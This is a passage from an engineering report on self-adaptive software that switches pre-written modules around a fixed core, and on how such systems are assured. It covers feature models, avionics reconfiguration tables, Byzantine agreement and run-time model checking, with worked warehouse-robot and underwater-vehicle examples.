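# Software that switches its own functions on and off around a fixed core: how it works, why it is hard to guarantee, and what to verify before deployment

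## How a program with a fixed core and optional modules works

Some programs change what they do while running, without human intervention, by switching ready-made parts of themselves on and off. An underwater survey vehicle's software may shut down a sensor to save battery. A database may load an extra search index when it receives a certain kind of query. Researchers call such software self-adaptive. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as coping with changes and uncertainties that are hard or impossible to deal with before the software runs.

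These programs consist of a core and modules. The *core* is always present and includes the code that loads and removes the modules; the program may not change it. The *modules* are functions that programmers finished before deployment and that the program can switch on or off. A *configuration* is the set of modules active at one moment, with their settings, and a *switch* is a change from one configuration to another while the program runs. The *selector* is the part of the program that decides which configuration to use. It may follow rules, optimise a score or be a trained model.

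A system can fail even if its manufacturer has tested every module separately, because modules that work well alone may interfere with each other. A failure that appears only when certain modules are active together is called an *interaction fault*. Whether the system fails can also depend on when the switch happens and what led the selector to make it.

### Three kinds of self-change

The mildest kind of adaptation is adjusting a parameter. *A Survey on Engineering Approaches for Self-Adaptive Systems (Extended Version)* (Krupitzer, Breitbach and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that sets the number of running servers according to the current workload. The code stays the same, but even this kind of adaptation gets complicated when parameters depend on one another.

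In the most extreme case, a program writes new code for itself. AI coding agents now do this. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that edit their own source code based on earlier attempts at a task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's parameters and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The parameters stay fixed in that work, but the agent may rewrite the rest, including its control logic, from one generation to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents" in which even the mechanism that produces the improvements can be edited, so no part of the agent's code remains as a fixed core.

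Choosing among pre-written modules, the subject here, falls between these extremes. The program changes which code is active but never changes the code itself.

The research literature classifies adaptation slightly differently. *Composing adaptive software* (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two general approaches, parameter adjustment and "compositional adaptation". Compositional adaptation exchanges components of a running program and can add algorithms for concerns that nobody foresaw during development. Krupitzer and colleagues adopt this division and count switching between algorithms that a component already contains as parameter adjustment. A program that chooses from a fixed set of modules can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether it loads and unloads the modules or only switches between them.

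*Variability Management in Dynamic Software Product Lines for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a survey of published approaches, separates closed variability, where the program activates and deactivates features that designers defined in advance, from open variability, where unforeseen features can join at run time. This distinction matters to anyone who has to vouch for the system. With closed variability, every module exists before deployment, so engineers can test each one and count the combinations, which number 2ⁿ for *n* modules that can each be on or off. However, the program has no module for situations the designers did not foresee, and adding a variant means redesigning the model.

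### A warehouse robot and its twenty configurations

The example used from here on is invented. A robot moves goods around a warehouse. Its core consists of motor control, the emergency stop and the module manager, which is the code that loads and removes modules. It has five modules:

- The depth camera measures the distance to obstacles ahead.
- Fast driving lets the robot travel at a higher speed than motor control alone allows.
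- Load lifting raises and lowers the fork.
- Remote assistance lets a person look through the robot's sensors and send instructions.
- Energy saving caps the power that the motors and sensors draw.

The designers set two rules. Fast driving requires the depth camera, because a faster robot has to detect obstacles from farther away. Fast driving also cannot be combined with energy saving, because the power cap would leave the motors with too little power. A configuration that satisfies the stated rules is a *permitted configuration*.

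Five modules give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. When fast driving is off, neither rule applies, so the other four modules can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 permitted combinations. When fast driving is on, the camera must be on and energy saving must be off. Only load lifting and remote assistance can then vary, which gives 2² = 4 more. The rules therefore permit 20 combinations and exclude 12.

| Fast driving | Depth camera | Energy saving | Combinations | Permitted |
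|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | on or off | 16 | 16 |
| on | on | off | 4 | 4 |
| on | on | on | 4 | 0 |
| on | off | on or off | 8 | 0 |

A configuration can be permitted and still be unsafe. The two rules allow fast driving and load lifting to be active together, but they do not cover whether the robot can brake from full speed with a heavy pallet on a raised fork. If it cannot, the permitted configuration has an interaction fault.

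### Feature models and dynamic software product lines

Engineers write down such rules in a *feature model*. It arranges the functions of a program, its features, in a tree. The tree marks each one as mandatory or optional and groups alternatives, and the designers then add constraints across the branches, chiefly "requires" and "excludes". Rosenmüller, Siegmund and colleagues (2011), in *Tailoring Dynamic Software Product Lines*, use a small database system as their illustration, with features for indexing, queries, transactions and logging. They point out that any formula of propositional logic can serve as a constraint. For the robot, two formulas are enough:

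fast driving → depth camera

not (fast driving and energy saving)

Once the rules are formulas, they can be given to a SAT solver, a standard program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Rosenmüller and colleagues use one to check a complete selection of features proposed by a person or another program. When a rule states only part of what the new configuration must contain, the solver fills in the rest. For example, if the robot has energy saving on and the camera off, and a rule requires fast driving, the solver returns a configuration with fast driving and the camera on, and energy saving off.

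Unlike this small example, real models are too large for a designer to keep in mind. *An overview of Dynamic Software Product Line architectures and techniques* (Capilla, Bosch and colleagues, 2014) describes hundreds of "requires" and "excludes" dependencies, which manufacturers traditionally check with offline tools before they ship. A program that reconfigures itself has to repeat part of that checking while it runs, because activating one feature may affect another that is already active.

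The feature model comes from manufacturing practice. A company that sells many variants of one program builds a *software product line*, a stock of reusable parts from which it assembles a variant for each customer. According to Bashari, Bagheri and Du's *Dynamic Software Product Line Engineering* (2017), the company usually chooses the parts when it designs, compiles or links the program, and the product does not change afterwards. A *dynamic software product line* postpones this choice until the program is running and allows the choice to change many times.

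Under the definition that Bashari and colleagues adopt, a dynamic product line must be able to reconfigure at run time, but it does not have to make reconfiguration decisions automatically. One in which a technician picks the features from a menu still counts. The difficulties this report covers arise mostly when the program picks the features.

Designers also decide how finely to divide the program into modules. In Rosenmüller and colleagues' approach, a compiler first merges features into larger loadable units, one of which usually serves as the base program that is always present. Merging leaves fewer units to switch on and off. If the robot's designers merged the depth camera and fast driving into one module, 16 combinations would remain, 12 of them permitted, but the robot could no longer drive slowly with its camera on.

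### From a sensor reading to a new configuration

The usual account of how a program adapts itself comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003). It divides a self-managing system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and a manager, which observes and changes that element. The manager runs a loop of four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that use a shared store of knowledge, so the loop is called MAPE-K.

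The robot is in the middle of a shift, with its depth camera, fast driving and load lifting active. *Monitoring* gathers and filters readings of the battery charge, the quality of the camera's data, the strength of the wireless link and the traffic in the aisles. *Analysing* compares these readings with the goals. Dust has settled on the lens and many distance readings are missing, so fast driving no longer has the data it depends on.

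*Planning* then chooses a target configuration and the steps to reach it. The target might be load lifting with remote assistance, so that a person can look at the problem while the robot continues at ordinary speed. Fast driving has to be switched off before the camera, because the opposite order would take the robot through a configuration that the rules forbid. In *executing*, the module manager carries out the steps. All four functions read and update the shared *knowledge*, which here holds the list of modules, the feature model, the current configuration and the latest readings. The next pass through the loop shows whether the change helped.

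(The word "monitor" has a second use in this field. Monitoring in the loop only collects data, whereas a *monitor*, as the term is used from here on, is a small separate program that watches the system and can overrule it.)

Analysis may also forecast problems, such as the battery not lasting the shift. Krupitzer and colleagues consider this better for users because it spares them interruptions. They add that many systems only react to events because forecasting algorithms are complex to develop and a wrong forecast can trigger a bad adaptation.

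The selector operates in the analysing and planning steps, where designs differ most. Among the systems that Bashari and colleagues compare, MoRE, a reconfiguration engine for smart homes, uses rules that pair a condition with the features to activate or deactivate. MADAM, for mobile devices, scores every configuration by its predicted desirability in the current circumstances and selects the best.

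Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, show what such a score looks like in detail. Their example is an underwater vehicle with *n* sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as its salinity. The software sets the vehicle's speed and a value xᵢ for each sensor, 1 for on and 0 for off. The vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among the settings that meet both demands, the software picks one with the lowest

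cost = w₁E + w₂/sp

where E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres, sp is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the owner cares about saving the battery as against finishing sooner. Turning a sensor on or off consumes energy too, so the switch has a price of its own. And if the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it must reduce the speed to zero. Standing still is this vehicle's *fallback*, a simple, verified mode of operation to which a system returns when something is wrong.

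The two-second limit shows that time is a practical constraint on planning. Rezende Silva, John and colleagues (2026), in *Plan your Self-Adaptation!*, study robots whose current configuration affects which later tasks they can perform. Some earlier software picks a configuration only as each task begins, without regard to the rest of the mission. Another earlier method looked ahead by computing an optimal policy, which took 15.1 seconds on average for a ground robot with six configurations on a map of 58 points. Rezende Silva and colleagues instead compute a plan that is good enough and recompute it when conditions change. In their ground-robot tests, this was three times as fast at the median as the optimal method, with nearly the same route length and remaining charge. Giving up the guarantee of an optimum seems worthwhile there, at least on maps like the ones they tried.

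A trained model can also act as the selector. Li and colleagues review work that uses language models for every function of the loop, including analysis and planning.

### Loading, connecting, starting, stopping, removing

Once the selector has chosen a configuration, the core has to put it in place. *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (Swanbeck, Salfity and colleagues, 2026) describes a component manager for robots that illustrates the sequence well, although its set of modules isn't fixed, because it accepts modules that are new to the robot. A person plugs in a USB drive with new software. Before loading anything, the manager checks that the software is compatible with the robot's processor and that there is enough disk space and graphics memory. It then loads the program and copies a small database that describes what the module can do.

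Next it *connects* the module by creating a container, an enclosed environment that keeps the module separate from the rest, and giving it the right network settings. Then it *starts* the container. The other software can now call the module's functions through the libraries in the database, and the planner can include the module's actions in a plan.

To remove a module, the manager stops the containers, deletes the program and clears the database entries. It also alerts other robots on the network, which might otherwise make plans that rely on a function that no longer exists.

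The manager can be much stricter when the stock of modules is closed. The warehouse robot's manager has a list of five modules and can refuse any others. It can also check each requested configuration against the feature model before changing any module.

In the framework of Rosenmüller and colleagues, deactivating a feature is separate from removing it. A deactivated feature keeps its state, and the program can reactivate it later. If the warehouse robot deactivates load lifting, the module still holds the last known height of the fork. If the robot removes the module and loads it again, that information is lost unless someone wrote code to save it. Rosenmüller and colleagues caution that a feature that works when loaded at start-up may not work when loaded while the program is running, because the data already in memory has to stay consistent.

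A module can also be in a state between on and off. Capilla and colleagues cite a lifecycle with intermediate states such as "suspending" and "reconfiguring", and a running system spends time in them. The core therefore has to wait for a *safe point* (quiescence in the technical literature), a moment when it can replace a module without interrupting unfinished work. The load-lifting module, for example, is not at a safe point while a pallet is halfway up to a shelf.

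### Why designers want it

The simplest alternative is to keep one configuration permanently. According to Swanbeck and colleagues, manufacturers often deploy robots this way, and the only widely used form of reconfiguration is adjusting parameters. Adaptation may be more common in software generally. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) cites a large 2023 survey which found that industry widely applies the principles of architecture-based adaptation, in which a program uses a model of its own structure to select changes. The two findings can both be true because the survey isn't limited to robots and covers more than loading and unloading modules.

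Designers accept the extra trouble because parts fail and surroundings change. The main test case of Rezende Silva and colleagues is an underwater robot that inspects a pipeline. It has six thrusters, and when one fails, the software must reconfigure to recover it. The robot can search in a spiral at three altitudes, each requiring a minimum visibility, so it switches to a lower search in murky water. When the battery is critically low, the robot has to stop inspecting and recharge, which requires another configuration. The designers described all these alternatives before the mission, but they could not know which ones the robot would need or when.

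A third reason is that there may be nobody to ask, or nobody who can keep up. Operators cannot stay in contact with an underwater vehicle like the one Calinescu and colleagues describe while it is on a mission. Kephart and Chess expected corporate computing systems to become too complex for even skilled administrators to configure by hand, and to change too fast for them to respond in time. The argument is weaker for the warehouse robot, which can usually stop in the aisle until somebody walks over. How much self-selection is worth having depends a good deal on the consequences of stopping to wait.

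### Four positions and three questions

Anyone who uses such software for serious work will eventually have to present an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers disagree about what that argument should be based on.

One approach is to approve every configuration in advance and restrict the selector to those. Another is to check each choice while the system runs, using current information about its condition. A third is to leave the selector and most of the modules unproven but limit what they can do with a small verified monitor, backed by a fallback. The most cautious approach is to keep functions that the software chooses for itself out of critical systems.

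Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is whether engineers can check every combination of modules, since each added module doubles the number of combinations. The second is whether switching between safe configurations is itself safe, even in the middle of a task. The third is whether anyone can trust the part that chooses the modules, particularly when it is a trained model, as in AI agents that pick from a set of ready-made tools.

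## First position: approve every configuration in advance

One way to make self-changing software trustworthy is to give it very few configurations to choose from. Before deployment, engineers draw up a short list, test each configuration as thoroughly as if it were the only one, and restrict the selector to that list. For the warehouse robot, they might approve four of the 20 permitted configurations. They would exclude fast driving with load lifting unless the pair had passed a braking test. If the pair were excluded, an interaction fault between those two modules could do no harm, because the robot would never run them together.

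The selector also becomes easy to check, because it looks up the current condition in a table rather than scoring configurations or searching for a good one. An inspector can read the table row by row and judge whether each configuration suits its condition.

Aviation has good reason to approve configurations in advance. *New Challenges for Future Avionic Architectures* (Bieber, Boniol and colleagues, 2012) explains that certification practice requires a safety assessment and evidence of predictable timing for every configuration of a system. The shared computers in the airliners it describes have only one configuration, which the manufacturer certifies completely. Going from one approved configuration to a handful is a much smaller step than letting the aircraft create its own.

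### Computers that several functions share

Until the end of the 1990s, most airliners had a separate computer for each function. As airlines asked for more functions, these computers became too heavy and bulky. *Integrated modular avionics* replaces them with fewer, standard computers that each run several applications. According to Bieber, Boniol and colleagues, the Airbus A380 has half as many processing units as earlier generations.

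Sharing hardware creates new ways to fail. In one example, a minor fault in the aircraft sets off a flood of maintenance messages, which delays the navigation data that flight control needs from the same network. The remedy is *partitioning*, which gives each application fixed time slots in a repeating schedule and its own area of memory that no other application can alter. An application that crashes or runs too long then cannot take memory or processor time from the others.

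Partitioning makes it practical to approve several configurations. An application is no longer tied to one computer, so it can run on another if its own fails. Because applications sharing its computer cannot interfere with it, engineers can reuse much of the evidence they gathered about it in the first configuration.

(Avionics engineers call the shared computers "modules", which is why the computers below have names such as M4. In the terminology used here, the modules are the applications.)

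### DIANA's table of configurations

An aircraft may take off only if the equipment on its Minimum Equipment List is working. One failed computer can therefore keep it at the gate, and manufacturers usually guard against this by installing extra hardware, which adds weight and increases fuel use. The European research project DIANA looked for a way to use less extra hardware. *Enhanced Dispatchability of Aircrafts using Multi-Static Configurations* (Engel, Jenn and colleagues, 2010) describes the project's solution, *multi-static reconfiguration*. Engineers define and qualify several fixed configurations during development, and the system selects one of them at start-up.

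Each computer tests itself when the power comes on. The computers then exchange their results until all the working ones have the same record of which computers are healthy. Each looks up this record, called the system health state, in a fixed table. If the table gives a different configuration from the active one, all the working computers select it and reboot.

Engel and colleagues illustrate this with four computers, M1 to M4, and five applications, A to E. The default configuration is C0. When M4 fails, the aircraft loses one of the three copies of A it needs for take-off.

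| Application | Needed for take-off | C0 (default) | C1 (M4 has failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, three copies | three copies | three copies, one now on M3 |
| B | yes, two copies | two copies | two copies |
| C | yes | runs | runs |
| D | no | runs on M3 | gives up its place to A |
| E | no | runs | dropped |

C1 lets the aircraft stay in service without D and E until it reaches a place where technicians can replace M4 and restore C0. Without C1, the crew would see a "NO GO" indication. Engineers had decided during development that D and E were dispensable and had validated the result, so the software did not have to work this out at the gate.

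### Agreeing on which computer has failed

The table is useful only if every computer looks up the same row. If M1 classified M4 as healthy while M3 classified it as failed, M1 would start C0 and M3 would start C1, and the aircraft would run a mixture of the two that nobody had approved.

A broken computer can cause such a disagreement by sending different messages to different neighbours, which engineers call a *Byzantine fault*. Engel and colleagues argue for guarding against such faults because there is evidence that they occur in real systems, and because proving that they could never matter here would take more effort than using a well-known algorithm that tolerates them.

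In these algorithms, one computer (the transmitter) sends its test result to all the others (the receivers), which then pass it on among themselves. The procedure runs once for each computer, so that each takes a turn as transmitter. It has to guarantee two properties:

- *Validity*: if the transmitter is working, every working receiver ends up with the value it sent.
- *Agreement*: any two working receivers end up with the same value, even if the transmitter is faulty.

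The number of computers required depends on whether they sign their messages. To tolerate *f* faulty computers, the system needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers if messages are unsigned, but *f* + 2 are enough if messages are signed. Both cases require *f* + 1 rounds of communication. To tolerate one faulty computer, the aircraft needs four computers without signatures or three with them. To tolerate two, it needs seven without signatures or four with them.

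Signatures help computers identify a transmitter that sends contradictory messages. Suppose there are three computers, and the transmitter X is faulty and reports "healthy" to Y and "failed" to Z. Y and Z then forward to each other the messages they received. Without signatures, Y cannot tell whether X sent contradictory messages or Z altered the one it received. If X signs its messages, Z cannot alter one undetected, so Y and Z each end up with two contradictory messages signed by X and classify X as faulty.

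The proof for larger systems uses a similar idea. Once a message carries *f* + 1 signatures, at least one signer must be a working computer, and that computer has already sent the message to every computer that had not yet received it. The DIANA team also formally verified the algorithm with a proof tool.

An earlier proposal signed messages with checksums, which are quick to compute, using a different secret key for each pair of computers. Engel and colleagues show how this fails. X can attach a checksum that looks right to Y for the value "healthy" and another that looks right to Z for the value "failed". When Y and Z forward their messages, each rejects the other's as damaged, and they finish with different answers. DIANA therefore used public-key signatures, which any receiver can check. These require a lot of computation for aircraft computers, and the team was still studying whether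 shorter keys would be good enough.

The quality of the self-test matters as much as the mathematics, because even a perfect protocol only produces agreement. If a defective computer passes its own test and reports "healthy" to everyone, the others will agree that it is healthy, and the table will return the wrong row.

The project built two demonstrators, a simplified flight warning system and a cabin air-conditioning system, each with three computers. The team simulated failures by feeding in bad test results or leaving one computer off. The hardest practical problem was that the computers did not start at the same moment. The algorithm relies on a known upper limit for message delays, and the team had to allow a tolerance of two seconds to two minutes, depending on the demonstration.

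### No central supervisor

SCARLETT, a larger European project that began in 2008, used a simpler design with one supervisor in charge. When a computer fails in a way that would ground the aircraft, the supervisor first tries resetting it. If that does not help, the supervisor finds a spare computer in a stored graph of validated configurations and has the lost applications loaded onto it. If any step goes wrong, the process stops and leaves the system in a safe configuration.

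Engel and colleagues accept that a central supervisor can work, but they object to the requirements it must meet. An undetected fault in the supervisor could affect every function it controls, so it has to be at least as dependable as the most critical of them. It also has to be available before any reconfiguration can take place, so reconfiguration cannot restore the supervisor if it fails. In DIANA, every computer runs its own copy of the reconfiguration program, and no single computer makes the decision.

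SCARLETT's own safety analysis lends some support to this worry. In *Preliminary Design of Future Reconfigurable IMA Platforms*, Bieber, Brunel and colleagues modelled the failures of each function involved in a reconfiguration. They found that a fault in the function that shuts down broken computers could shut down every computer, and that the function meant to catch this error ran on the same machine. That machine was not the supervisor, but the weakness also comes from concentrating control in one place. They recommended duplicating that machine, so the central design remains possible but needs more hardware.

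*Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis* (da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues, 2019) describes a middle way that keeps a central manager but puts a small client program on every computer. When the manager orders a switch, each affected client checks directly with the client on the component that has supposedly failed. If that check does not confirm the failure, the client stays in its current configuration.

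### On the ground, without asking the pilot

DIANA's system reconfigures only at start-up. Engel and colleagues say the method could in principle work in flight, but they left this out because it would raise new safety problems. Bieber, Boniol and colleagues allow up to 15 minutes for a major reconfiguration between flights, whereas one in flight generally has to finish within a few milliseconds. Between flights, the computers can also reboot, and the aircraft stays on the ground if no configuration works.

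DIANA can even disable the selector before departure. Once the computers have confirmed the configuration, they can switch to a schedule with no time slot for the reconfiguration program, so it cannot run during the flight.

The pilot always receives a summary, such as which functions are available, but does not have to confirm the change. Engel and colleagues wanted to minimize human involvement, which is reasonable here because engineers with test results have already decided that C1 is acceptable when M4 fails. A pilot at the gate has no better information for overruling them, but does need to know that D and E are missing. Only the return to C0 requires a person, as part of the repair.

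### What the European regulator requires

*AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out one accepted way to certify shared aircraft computers. Manufacturers may use another method if they can show that it is equally safe. The document builds on an industry guideline called DO-297 in the United States and ED-124 in Europe. Several of the document's provisions are directly relevant to a table of configurations.

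Manufacturers have to treat configuration data like any other part of the software. Aviation standards grade software from E up to A by the harm its failure could do, and the data must have the same grade as the component that uses it. A table that determines where flight-critical applications run therefore needs the same care as the most critical program code.

Each shared computer also comes with a *usage domain*, an exhaustive list of the settings and rules under which its manufacturer guarantees its behaviour. The company that assembles the system must verify that all the applications together stay within it. A software tool that generates or checks the configuration data must itself be qualified if it could introduce or miss an error that nothing else would catch. Any later change requires analysing its effects and retesting whatever it affects, so adding a row to the table after certification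 is a substantial job.

These rules suit multi-static reconfiguration because every configuration exists before certification. They have no separate procedure for a system that changes its own configuration. SCARLETT's partners met with EASA several times to discuss the technology's safety effects, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary*, the European Commission's account of the project.

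In *From Architecture Models to a Target Platform*, Lukić, Nöldeke and colleagues (2024) read DO-297 as not excluding configuration changes while the system runs, since it mentions configuration data that can "activate or deactivate modules, resources, or functions". This support is weak because the guideline's example is software with options for different versions of an aircraft, and a manufacturer cannot infer from the absence of a ban what evidence a regulator would accept.

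### From the gate to the air

Since 2024, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and their partners have been working on changing systems during operation. Lukić, Nöldeke and colleagues built a small flight assistance system in which one application locates nearby aircraft from their radio broadcasts and a spare application does the same with cameras. In an emulator, they stopped the first application and started the spare while the rest of the system kept running. They had specified the complete configuration beforehand, including the spare. The operating system they used can start and stop partitions during operation but cannot create new ones.

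Lukić, Durak and colleagues (2025) went on to study the timing in *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Reconfiguration in Integrated Modular Avionics*. They simulated five applications, three of which (flight control, braking and the crew's interface) had spares, and made the originals of those three fail at random moments. They calculated from measured execution times that one switch takes at most about 186 microseconds, assuming one of the operations involved takes negligible time. Over ten seconds, the braking application missed one of its 5,000 scheduled runs, and the other applications missed none.

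In a second simulation, eleven of twelve applications switched to spares. Two applications missed one run each, including the one that had not switched. The researchers attribute this to accumulated delay. Eleven switches at 186 microseconds each take just over two milliseconds, which is longer than the two-millisecond slot each application had. Partitioning is supposed to prevent this kind of disturbance, but the program that carries out the switches has a higher priority than the applications and can delay the whole schedule. Approving each configuration separately would not have revealed the problem, because it arises during the switch.

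The December 2025 conference poster *Enhancing Fault Tolerance in ARINC 653-compliant Partitioned Systems* likewise reports a trade-off between fault tolerance and processing overhead. Lukić, Durak and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study and still have to repeat it on real hardware. In both DLR studies, engineers still choose the possible configurations in advance, but the system may now move between them while it is running.

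### When the table has no row

Every row costs money because, as Engel and colleagues write, engineers have to define, integrate and validate each configuration as a separate system. They had planned a tool for this but ran out of time and budget, so they integrated the alternatives by hand. Some rows are also impossible, because an application may depend on a sensor or motor that is wired to one computer.

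The number of possible rows grows quickly. Bieber, Boniol and colleagues consider an aircraft with four groups of computers, each with five working computers and one spare. If a failed computer's applications can move only to the spare in their own group, each group has six possible arrangements (nothing has moved, or one of the five has), and the aircraft has 6⁴ = 1,296. If they can move to any free spare in the aircraft, it has 146,001. Bieber, Boniol and colleagues suggest certifying whole families of configurations, or certifying the process that generates them. Without a way to check so many combinations, the list has to stay short, which leaves more situations without an entry.

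Supporters of this position have a good answer for equipment failures. Da Fontoura and colleagues point out that aircraft developers usually identify all the failure modes during development because the safety assessment requires it. Developers can therefore work out the reconfigurations in advance too. In the da Fontoura design, a program goes through the possible failures one at a time and looks for an arrangement in which every application still meets its deadlines. If it finds none, the table records a failed state. Designers can then see which failures the aircraft cannot tolerate and decide whether to add hardware.

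A missing row also does less harm than a wrong one. In SCARLETT's safety analysis, failing to reconfigure has no safety effect of its own, because the aircraft is no worse off than it would be without the feature. An incorrect reconfiguration can be catastrophic, because several functions may misbehave without anyone noticing. If that is right, it makes sense to accept some cancelled flights to avoid ever running an untested configuration.

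This reasoning is strongest at the gate, where doing nothing is safe. In flight, a missing row means a function stays lost, even though an untested configuration might have restored it. The system then needs a fallback that works without the failed equipment.

It is also weaker when the trouble comes from the surroundings. A designer can list the computers that might fail, but not everything that might happen in a warehouse. Suppose somebody spills oil in an aisle. The robot's camera is clean and its battery is full, and the table's row for those readings selects fast driving. The engineers tested that configuration thoroughly, but only on a dry floor.

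## Second position: check each choice while the system runs

The engineers wrote their table before there was oil on the warehouse floor, so they could not account for it. The second position is to do part of the checking while the system runs, when such facts are known. The program measures its current circumstances, calculates whether each candidate configuration would meet the requirements, and adopts a configuration only if it passes.

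Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the main argument for checking choices while the system runs. Before deployment, engineers have to reason about every state the system might enter. Once it is running, many of the unknowns have definite values. For example, designers can only estimate a network delay, but a running program can measure it. The program then needs to examine only the current state and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, which leaves time to check cases that engineers could never have reached during development.

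To make these calculations, the program must keep a model of the system and its surroundings up to date. Researchers call this a *model at run time*. The usual tool for analysing it is a *model checker*, a program that checks whether a stated property holds by working through the model's possible states. In a probabilistic model, the steps between states have probabilities or rates, so a probabilistic model checker can calculate how likely a robot is to finish its round before the battery runs out, or how much energy it will use on average.

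### What ENTRUST proves before deployment

Calinescu and colleagues use the underwater vehicle as the main example for their method, ENTRUST, which covers every step from design to assurance case. In ENTRUST, they assume that the vehicle itself already works and concentrate on the controller that adapts it.

Engineers describe each of the controller's four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. A model checker called UPPAAL then examines how the four behave together. For the vehicle, it confirmed nine general properties, including that the controller never gets stuck, finishes every analysis it begins, and carries out every plan it makes. It also confirmed the vehicle's safety rule that the controller plans a speed of zero if the analysis takes more than two seconds. Checking a general property typically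 took several minutes and always less than twelve, which is acceptable while the vehicle is still on shore.

For the UPPAAL check, the engineers replaced the sensors and the run-time calculations with simple stand-ins that together trigger every path through the controller. The result therefore holds for any sensor readings, however inaccurate, and any outcome of the calculations.

A proof about a diagram is of little use if a programmer makes a mistake when turning the diagram into code. ENTRUST avoids this step with a small interpreter that executes the automata directly. The verified part of the system still depends on this interpreter, which has been tested but not proved correct.

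### Choosing sensors by calculation

A probabilistic model checker called PRISM does the remaining work during the mission. In Calinescu and colleagues' detailed example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 deteriorates from four measurements per second to one.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 5 | 4 | 1 (previously 4) |
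| Energy per measurement | 3 J | 2.4 J | 2.1 J |
| Energy to switch on | 10 J | 8 J | 5 J |
| Energy to switch off | 2 J | 1.5 J | 1 J |

The new rate triggers an analysis of 147 candidates, which combine the seven ways to have at least one sensor on with 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. For each candidate, PRISM calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use over 10 metres.

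A faster vehicle spends less time on each stretch, and its measurements are also less accurate. Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *UNDERSEA*, a simulator for the same vehicle, give the probability that a measurement is accurate enough as 1 − α·sp, where sp is the speed and α is a number below 0.15 that depends on the sensor. The calculations here assume α = 0.08 for all three sensors. Since 10 metres take 10/sp seconds, the sums over the active sensors are:

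accurate measurements = (10/sp) × (1 − α·sp) × Σrᵢ

energy = (10/sp) × Σrᵢeᵢ + switching energy

Here rᵢ is a sensor's measurement rate and eᵢ its energy per measurement. The model adds the energy of switching on for every active sensor and the energy of switching off for every inactive one.

At 3.2 metres per second, the stretch lasts 3.125 seconds, and sensors 1 and 2 together make 9 × 3.125 = 28.1 measurements. The accuracy is 1 − 0.08 × 3.2 = 0.744, so about 20.9 of them are good enough, just above the required 20. The measurements use (5 × 3 + 4 × 2.4) × 3.125 = 76.9 joules. Switching adds 10 + 8 + 1 = 19 joules, so the total is 95.9, well under the limit of 120. With the example's weights (w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 200), the cost is 95.9 + 200/3.2 = 158.4.

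| Active sensors | Speed | Accurate measurements (at least 20) | Energy (at most 120 J) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2.8 m/s | 13.9 | 56.8 J | fails |
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 m/s | 37.8 | 142 J | fails |
| 1 and 2 | 3.2 m/s | 20.9 | 95.9 J | 158.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.4 m/s | 21.4 | 101.5 J | 160.4 |

The old configuration no longer takes enough accurate measurements (13, according to Calinescu and colleagues). Sensors 1 and 2 take plenty at 2 metres per second, but they use too much energy because the vehicle spends so long on each stretch. ENTRUST selected sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The advantage of this configuration over using all three sensors is small in this calculation and depends on the owner's priorities. If the owner cared more about speed and raised w₂ to 350, using all three sensors would have the lower cost.

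The requirement in PRISM concerns the *expected* number of measurements, so individual stretches can fall short even though the average is 20.9. If measurements arrive at random moments, as the model assumes, more than a third of the 10-metre stretches would have fewer than 20 accurate measurements. An owner who needs 20 on nearly every stretch has to write a different requirement, and checking the system against the original one will not reveal that it was too weak.

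### Failures, recoveries and the two-second limit

Calinescu and colleagues ran the vehicle in a simulator for 2,100 seconds of mission time and made its sensors deteriorate and recover. A vehicle that kept its initial configuration would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres while sensor 3 was poor, 15 while sensor 2 was poor, and 7 while both were. ENTRUST switched on sensor 1 each time. When both of the other sensors had deteriorated, it used sensor 1 alone and slowed the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second. The vehicle also switched the poor sensors on briefly at intervals to test them, because it could not detect their recovery while they were off.

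In 120 further experiments with three to six sensors, the team chose the energy consumption values and weights at random. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

Their second system trades currencies. It chooses between two providers for each of six services, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations, and each run must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and take at most five seconds. When one source of market data became unreliable, the software replaced it with a much more reliable one. The gain in reliability allowed it to switch another service to a provider that was faster but slightly less reliable. A rule that dealt with each service separately would have missed the second change. If the software finds no suitable combination within two seconds, it skips the trade.

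On a laptop, checking all the vehicle's candidates took less than 1.5 seconds, and checking all 64 trading configurations took less than 2 seconds. The vehicle's time is uncomfortably close to the limit, since a slower computer would often leave the vehicle standing still. Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors at the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 candidates, each with a larger model. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

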